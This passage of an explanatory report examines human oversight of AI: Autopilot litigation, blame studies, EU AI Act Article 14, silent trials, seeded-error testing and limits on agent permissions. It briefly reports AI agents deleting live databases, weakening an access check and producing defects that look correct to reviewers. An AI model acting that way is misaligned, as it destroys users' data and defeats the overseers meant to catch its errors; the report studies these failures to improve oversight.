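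- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). Applied to Tesla's share, that limit would cut the $200 million to about $128 million.

The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict on 9 November 2026 (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

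This outcome is hard to describe as a moral crumple zone, because McGee could steer and brake at any time, which gave the jury good reason to assign him most of the fault, and the company still faces an enormous bill. The kind of court probably explains much of the contrast with Tempe. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, and injured people have a reason to sue the party that can pay. A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty, and it does not judge a company that prosecutors never charge.

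One verdict is also a small sample. Jalopnik reports that Tesla has since settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits, so no jury will divide the fault in those cases.

The crumple zone seems most likely where an investigation stops at the last person who could have acted. It doesn't describe every failure. For example, Central Command disciplined nobody after the Patriot crew shot down the RAF Tornado.

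### Whom do people blame?

In the first of two studies in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital after an accident involving AI, a human doctor or both. According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, when AI was involved, people held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to file a complaint or consider legal action.

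The second study compared three ways of working, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes:

- Autonomous: the AI does the main task, and the doctor has a limited oversight role.
- Sequential: the AI produces an output, which the doctor then reviews or builds on.
- Interactive: the doctor forms an independent assessment and works the AI's input into it.

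Study participants blamed the hospital less, and were less inclined to complain, when told that the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. The business school suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is good advice if doctors work that way, but the participants were reacting to a description, and a hospital could change its description without giving doctors any more time to think.

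These results can be reconciled with the earlier experiments on AI-induced responsibility, in which people blamed a human more for having an AI partner, because there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide. If people think that software can't really answer for a mistake, they may assign more of the blame to the doctor and to the hospital that bought the software.

In a September 2026 survey, US factory, construction and warehouse workers mostly blamed their bosses for a mistake in a safety procedure. TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment, polled 514 workers and showed each of them one version of a scenario about the mistake, as Tilo (2026) reports in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*

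| Who wrote the procedure | Blamed leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI, with no review | 56% |
| A person | 49% |
| AI, with review | 39% |

Only 9% blamed the employee who handled the unreviewed AI document, which is poor evidence for a crumple zone. But adding a review cut the share who blamed leadership or the safety department by 17 percentage points. If some of that blame moved to the reviewer, the reviewer's signature protects managers as well as workers. With three groups of equal size, a 17-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the 7-point gap between the unreviewed AI document and the one written by a person could easily do so.

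The same survey suggests that managers may think many reviews are happening when they are not. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Only 18% of workers knew of a formal policy on who is responsible for an error. TRADESAFE has an interest in making workplace safety look neglected, but these gaps are large.

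In medicine, the individual clinician is still an obvious person to blame. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* surveyed people in Romania, who could name several parties as responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis; 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the doctors thought that the clinician alone was responsible, and none thought that the developer alone was. Such surveys don't predict verdicts, and *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites experiments in which mock jurors did not judge doctors more harshly for following AI advice that matched the usual standard of care.

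### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing, public benefits and medicine. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and lists what the overseer must be able to do. The examples below come from cases described earlier and are only illustrations, since the Act did not govern any of them.

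| The overseer must be able to | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Thai nurses sometimes took a rejected image to mean a healthy eye |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A Reno officer explained away identity documents that contradicted a face match |
| Interpret the output correctly | An 85% face match does not mean an 85% chance of guilt |
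| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Some Michigan claimants received fraud findings that no official had looked at |
| Stop the system safely | A user could not stop her agent from her phone |

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since a language model's planted mistakes misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

The Act puts these duties on organisations, not on the overseer personally. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also build in the necessary controls where that is technically feasible and tell customers what other measures to take. The deployer, such as a hospital or a benefits office, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, if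 the system becomes dangerous, suspend its use and report the problem.

A hospital must name qualified staff for each high-risk AI system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities. These duties do not prevent a patient from suing the doctor under national law.

European data protection law separately limits decisions made solely by automated means. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that putting a clinician in the process may not satisfy that law if the clinician routinely defers to the AI. An organisation that wants to rely on human review may therefore need evidence that its reviewers sometimes disagree with the AI.

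Article 14 is not yet binding on these systems, so there is no record of enforcement to judge it by. An amendment passed in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as policing and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. The Act also excludes military systems and leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation, so it would not have covered Lavender or Autopilot in the same way as a hospital's software.

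### Clinician review in American law

EU law makes human oversight a requirement for regulated systems, whereas US medical-device law can treat the possibility of human review as a reason not to regulate software. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

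The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that clinicians should be able to "apply their own judgment when making final decisions". The exemption depends on what the software lets clinicians review, not on how many errors they catch. A clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation may still miss the mistake, as the dermatologists using CORA often did when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

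The law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI. He told Michigan Law that many physicians trained before anyone taught the subject. In the short term, he wants hospitals to give clinicians a clear and limited role in oversight, with training and support. In the long term, he wants the FDA to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to check random samples of the AI's work after it goes on sale.

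Testing the AI without expert help would at least stop developers from counting on a doctor to fix its mistakes, but it wouldn't remove the need for local checks. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the building instead of the disease.

### Do oversight rules make things worse?

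Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, made the best-known case against these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After reviewing 41 policies, he argued roughly as follows:

1. The policies expect people to catch an algorithm's errors and decide when to override it.
2. Research shows that people mostly can't do this reliably, even with explanations or the freedom to disagree.
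3. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency used the algorithm.

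Several writers on medicine share his concern. Abulibdeh et al. (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call human oversight "symbolic reassurance", partly because working constraints prevent clinicians from properly questioning an AI's output. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025) adds that the demand for constant training in digital skills puts undue strain on physicians. The hospital experiments also support the third step of Green's argument. Hearing that a doctor was involved reduced complaints, though the study did not test whether the doctor's involvement prevented any errors.

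One reply is that step 2 is too pessimistic, because child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County often corrected for scores that were too low. But they did much worse with scores that were too high, so the case supports only the narrower conclusion that oversight can work for particular errors. Someone still has to measure which errors those are.

Step 3 can also be disputed. Michigan let MiDAS issue fraud findings without any human review, which shows that a government doesn't need the excuse of oversight to adopt a bad system. Abolishing oversight rules would not by itself produce better algorithms. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks and meet standards for data and accuracy, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Green's objection still applies to a regulator or agency that treats a named overseer as proof of safety.

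The disagreement is partly about whether overseers fail because of human nature or because of their working conditions. If the conditions are to blame, the law could require better ones.

### Four conditions for real oversight

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, from Duke University's health AI programme and the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC, take the second view in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (2026). Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment* summarises the four conditions they think an overseer needs. The table compares these conditions with the AI Act.

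| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Understandable abilities and limits; trained and competent overseers | Whether they can tell that a particular output is wrong |
| Time to assess its outputs | No specific amount; deployers must provide "support" | Caseloads and deadlines |
| Authority to challenge its recommendations | Power to ignore or override the output | Whether managers discourage people from using it |
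| Practical ability to intervene | A stop button or similar procedure | Whether harm occurs before anyone can use it |

The Act does fairly well, at least on paper, at ensuring that the human overseer has the authority and technical means to intervene. It only partly ensures that they have the necessary knowledge, and it hardly protects their time. Like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, it sets no minimum time for a review. A hospital could train a nurse thoroughly, give her full authority to reject the AI's advice, and then send her 60 alerts in a shift. If each took 10 minutes to check, the alerts alone would take 10 hours. A court might eventually decide that such oversight is not "effective", but until then the nurse would have to work that way.

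*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes similar conditions and adds that clinicians must be able to work safely when the system is unavailable. It would also divide responsibility by what each party can control. Developers would answer for validating their updates, hospitals for testing and monitoring the system locally, and clinicians for interpreting its output for each patient. This seems fairer than holding the doctor responsible for everything, since the doctor can't inspect the training data or stop an update.

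Even an overseer who meets all four conditions may lack independent evidence about the case. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, although police may be exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Two reviewers who meet all four conditions could still both confirm a match to an innocent lookalike if they have only the two photographs to compare.

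## Which design and testing practices reduce these failures?

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance with Article 14. A checklist might cover whether overseers know about automation bias and have a stop button. A test would record whether they notice and correctly overrule wrong outputs while monitoring the system for a set time. The checklist is cheaper, but an organisation can pass it without knowing how many errors its overseers catch.

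There is little evidence about which practices reduce these failures. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject either studies artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. The table ranks six practices by the best evidence for each.

| Practice | Best evidence | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the AI's output before anyone sees it | Shown in deployment | Faults that appear only with local data |
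| Seeded errors | Shown in deployment as a measurement, and in experiments as a way to improve detection | Reviewers who miss rare errors |
| Limited permissions, reversible actions and tested backups | Individual cases from deployment | Damage too fast for anyone to stop |
| Hazard analysis of people and machine together | Standard in aviation, only recommended for human-AI teams | Untested assumptions about people |
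| Confidential near-miss reporting | Long use in aviation, only recommended for AI | Warnings that never reach the people who need them |
| Practice without the aid | Only recommended | Deskilling |

Of these practices, the Swedish mammography programme's division of work has the strongest evidence because it was tested in a randomised trial, but few workplaces have a second reader to spare. Joint Activity Testing can show before launch which AI errors mislead people. The evidence for cognitive forcing is mixed, and drivers can fool the cameras that monitor them.

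### Recording the output before anyone uses it

In a silent trial, the AI processes real cases as they arrive, but staff work as usual without seeing its output. Researchers then compare the output with what happened to the patients.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model that used ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90, meaning that it would score a kidney that needed surgery higher than one that didn't 90% of the time. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, including 387 that did not need surgery.

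The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The researchers had suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of them had a blocked right kidney, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. A test on more of the old images would have missed the fault, because those were also JPEG files.

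A silent trial takes months and gives patients no benefit in the meantime. In the United States it also needs an ethics review and a decision on whether the software is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. Hospitals should decide in advance what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger and the doctors haven't noticed.

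A silent trial also can't show how staff would react to the output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC and included relatively little about how people would use the system. The review also found no formal guidelines for running these trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a six-stage rollout in which the silent trial comes third, followed by a small study with clinicians, a randomised trial and continued monitoring. Each stage needs a stopping rule that managers set before they see the results, or enthusiasm for the project may keep it going despite poor results.

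Agents are harder to test this way because each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a list of commands that nobody carried out soon stops resembling real work. Testing on a disposable copy of the live system is more realistic, but it is safe only if the agent has no credentials that reach the original. The PocketOS agent was working on a test copy when it deleted the live database.

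### Seeded errors in airport screening

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. A system called threat image projection adds the X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. When screeners suspect something, they press a button, and the system immediately shows them whether the item was a projection. If it was, they examine the bag again without it.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real items. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of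 passing a covert test.

Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, lower than their score on projections. A projection score of 90% therefore doesn't mean a screener will catch 90% of real threats, but airports can use the scores to compare screeners or follow changes over time.

The study did not test whether projections make screeners miss fewer threats. The X-ray machines also had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners searched for rare objects without an AI's advice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that seeding improves detection. In one of its experiments, 32 students searched for two rare letters among similar ones. When the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets, the students' detection of the other targets rose from 68% to 76%, without a significant increase in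 false alarms.

A hospital could do something similar by adding archived scans with wrong AI marks to a radiologist's list. If 3 of the 100 scans a radiologist reads each day are planted, and each takes two minutes, the test takes six minutes a day. Software has to remove every planted error whether or not the radiologist catches it, because one left in a real patient's record could do serious harm. Staff may also see the test as a trap, especially if managers use it to punish them.

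### What can 60 seeded errors show?

Suppose reviewers catch all 60 of the wrong outputs that a hospital plants. They may still miss some errors in general. If their true miss rate were 5%, the chance of a perfect score would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or just under 5%.

A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so 5% is roughly the highest rate that fits the result at the usual 95% confidence level. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same figure. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

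If the reviewers catch 48 of the 60, the estimated miss rate is 12/60, or 20%, but the uncertainty is large.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Estimated miss rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0% | up to about 5% |
| 60 | 48 | 20% | about 12% to 32% |
| 300 | 300 | 0% | up to about 1% |
| 300 | 240 | 20% | about 16% to 25% |

A hospital would need about 200 seeded errors before the change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in its miss rate from 20% to 10%. Small departments can pool results from all their reviewers, but the pooled result describes the department, not any one reviewer. Buser and colleagues found that it took an average of 125 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They consider this enough for comparing groups. Scores with consequences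 for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 projections per screener.

These calculations also assume that the seeded errors are independent and as hard to catch as real ones. A test using sixty versions of the same mistake, for example, would reveal little about the detection of other kinds.

### Why seeded errors must resemble real ones

In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, people again searched for two rare letters, but for some of them the extra trials contained only one of the two. Those people got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the target they had seen most often but did not examine more of the display, which may explain the result. If a hospital planted only wrong drug doses, its staff might therefore get better at catching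 wrong doses but continue to overlook allergies.

Seeded errors can also be too easy. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. Scores at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

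Planting realistic errors to test reviewers is harder with language models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards a model for work that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain may be ones reviewers struggle to see. A typing error invented by a manager would be a poor test of whether reviewers can catch them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

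The best material for testing reviewers is probably the AI's own past mistakes, once someone has independently confirmed the correct answers. The test set should include omissions, such as an archived scan with a confirmed cancer that the AI did not mark. It should also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) suggests introducing one known change into a verified reference, then comparing the results of a neutral request with those of an explicit request for an audit. If reviewers find the error only when told to look for it, they have the necessary skill, and the problem is their routine or workload.

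### Limiting what an agent can do

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's outputs doesn't reliably catch its errors, and that testers can't list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working. But supervision probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Limits on what an agent can access work however fast it acts, because they don't depend on a person noticing the error.

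A company that lets an agent repair software could set such limits as follows:

1. Give the agent its own account instead of the engineer's.
2. Let it read only what the task requires, and change only a test copy.
3. Make its credentials expire when the task ends.
4. Have its "delete" command move data to a holding area that the agent can't empty.
5. Keep backups under a separate account, and regularly restore one to check that it works.

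The last step shows how much damage a failure would do. If the company makes a backup every night and needs six hours to restore it, a deletion could lose up to a day of records and interrupt the service for six hours. A company that has never tried a restore doesn't know whether it would take six hours or fail.

Critical-systems engineers have long used the same principle. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that when engineers can't be confident in one component, another has to compensate, such as a "guard" that checks its behaviour while it runs. They say that relying on adjustments to the AI model itself is like letting the fox guard the henhouse. The Therac-20's protective circuits were a runtime guard of the kind they describe.

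The evidence consists of individual cases, so it can't show how many failures these limits would prevent. The limits also take time to set up, and engineers who keep getting blocked by them may give the agent broad access to get their work done. A company can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo some other actions, such as emailing confidential information. Limits don't stop bad changes that the agent has permission to make, such as the reversed access check on Lovable.

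### Hazard analysis before anyone builds the system

A hazard analysis looks for circumstances where a system could cause harm, so that designers can prevent them. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident involving a modern aircraft resulted from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. They trace all such failures to requirements that did not cover every hazard. Their main example is the 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor. This is a sweeping claim from two advocates of rigorous safety engineering, but it fits the official findings on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

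Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a version for human-AI teams. It has five steps, which the Thai eye clinics can illustrate:

1. Draw what the person and the machine each do, in order. The nurse takes a photograph, the software grades it, and the nurse advises the patient.
2. Mark each point where information passes between them, such as the message that the software has rejected an image.
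3. Apply a general list of possible failures. For example, the person may not understand the output.
4. Make the failure specific. The nurse thinks a rejected image shows a healthy eye.
5. Trace its causes and effects. A dark room causes the rejection, and the patient may go home without seeing a specialist.

A designer who did this before the launch might have changed the message or brought a lamp. Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented air traffic control system, but do not test whether it finds more hazards than other methods. The analysis also takes skilled people's time, and it can't find a hazard that none of them think of. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports major gaps in methods for testing systems that contain machine learning, so designers may identify a hazard and still have no good way to measure it.

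Asking a language model to draft the analysis could save time, but *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI's list will spend most of their effort checking it and too little looking for what it left out. The argument is theoretical, and the paper's figure of 60% to 70% of effort spent on checking is an estimate. Still, the argument is consistent with the experiments in which an AI's answer led professionals to depart from their own correct judgment. Siddique's alternatives include having engineers finish their own list before they see the AI's, which takes more time but keeps the two lists independent.

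### Confidential near-miss reporting

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details, so the regulator doesn't learn who made the report. The regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

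Near misses are useful because they outnumber cases of harm. If people catch a certain AI mistake in time 19 times out of 20, there will be 19 near misses for every case of harm. Even if people report only one in five near misses, an organisation will receive about four warnings for each case of harm.

The deletion at Replit, for example, followed smaller mistakes that the user had already noticed. But warnings also have to reach the people who need them, which didn't happen with Patriot or the Minab site, even though people had recorded the problems in advance.

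A reporting system needs experts to read the reports, a way to warn users of the same product, and legal protection for reporters. Companies may resist sharing information. Siddique notes that outsiders usually can't see incident databases because of worries about liability and intellectual property. Reporting also misses errors that nobody notices. Seeded errors can help because the organisation already knows where they are.

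### Practice without the aid

Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control in 1983, and the drop in cancer-related findings at the Polish colonoscopy clinics gives hospitals a reason to consider it. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) also lists loss of ability among six recurring risks of working with AI. But these sources are better evidence of the problem than of this remedy. The Polish study did not test whether scheduled practice would have kept detection rates up.

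Practising without AI on current patients' scans can put those patients at risk. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than ordinary double reading. If a programme that screens 100,000 women used ordinary double reading for 5% of them to give radiologists practice, it could detect about seven fewer cancers early (5,000 women at 1.4 per 1,000). Radiologists could instead practise on archived scans, which puts no patient at risk, though they may concentrate harder when they know it is an exercise.

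Practice must also cover the situations in which people will have to take over. The Air France pilots knew how to fly by hand but hadn't been trained to do this at high altitude. A hospital might run a drill in which the AI fails during a busy shift. Sessions without the AI also measure how well people do alone. An organisation needs that figure to tell whether the AI is helping.

### When is no human check safer than a nominal one?

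Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe. A weak check may still seem better than nothing, but reviewers can also overturn correct outputs. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and spoils a share w of the right ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the review reduces errors only when

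e × c > (1 − e) × w.

In a hypothetical example, an AI errs in 2% of cases (e), and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors (c) but spoils 1% of its correct outputs (w). In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 20 errors. The reviewer corrects eight and introduces about 10, leaving about 22. The review might still be worthwhile if the eight corrected errors would have been far more serious than the 10 introduced. An organisation can estimate c and w by seeding the review with both wrong and correct outputs.

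A reviewer who catches few errors can also create the false sense of security that Ben Green warns about. Suppose a system makes 30 errors, and a reviewer catches 10% of them without changing any correct decisions. That leaves 27 errors. But if managers would have insisted on a system with only 20 errors had they known how little the reviewer caught, the review has left them with 27 errors instead of 20. In that case, removing the reviewer helps only if the managers then demand the better system.

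Fully automatic action makes most sense in cases like automatic ground collision avoidance, where the danger is well defined, a person may react too slowly, and a mistaken intervention usually does little harm. Its drawback is that nobody is there to recognise a situation the designers didn't foresee, such as the pedestrian under the Cruise car.

Automatic refusal means the system declines to act outside set limits, whatever its user or operator wants. It could stop an agent from deleting a live database, or police software from issuing a face match based on a very blurred image. Refusal is a good default when doing nothing is safe, but a poor one for an aircraft in flight or a two-legged robot in mid-stride. Even correct refusals can burden people, as they did Thai patients who had to travel to another clinic. If a system refuses too often, people will look for a way around it.

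The remaining option is not to deploy the system. The case for this is strongest when mistakes are severe and hard to reverse, and the organisation can't provide either a real check or a safe automatic limit. Michigan's fraud software is a good example, because the state used it to penalise people on evidence that could not establish intent. In the European Union, once Article 14 applies, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to make human oversight effective or do without the system.

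The argument against rejecting an AI system is that people make mistakes too, as Penda's clinical officers often did without AI. An organisation that rejects one should therefore measure its existing error rate as carefully as the AI's. It can also keep running the AI silently to see whether the system has become good enough to reconsider.
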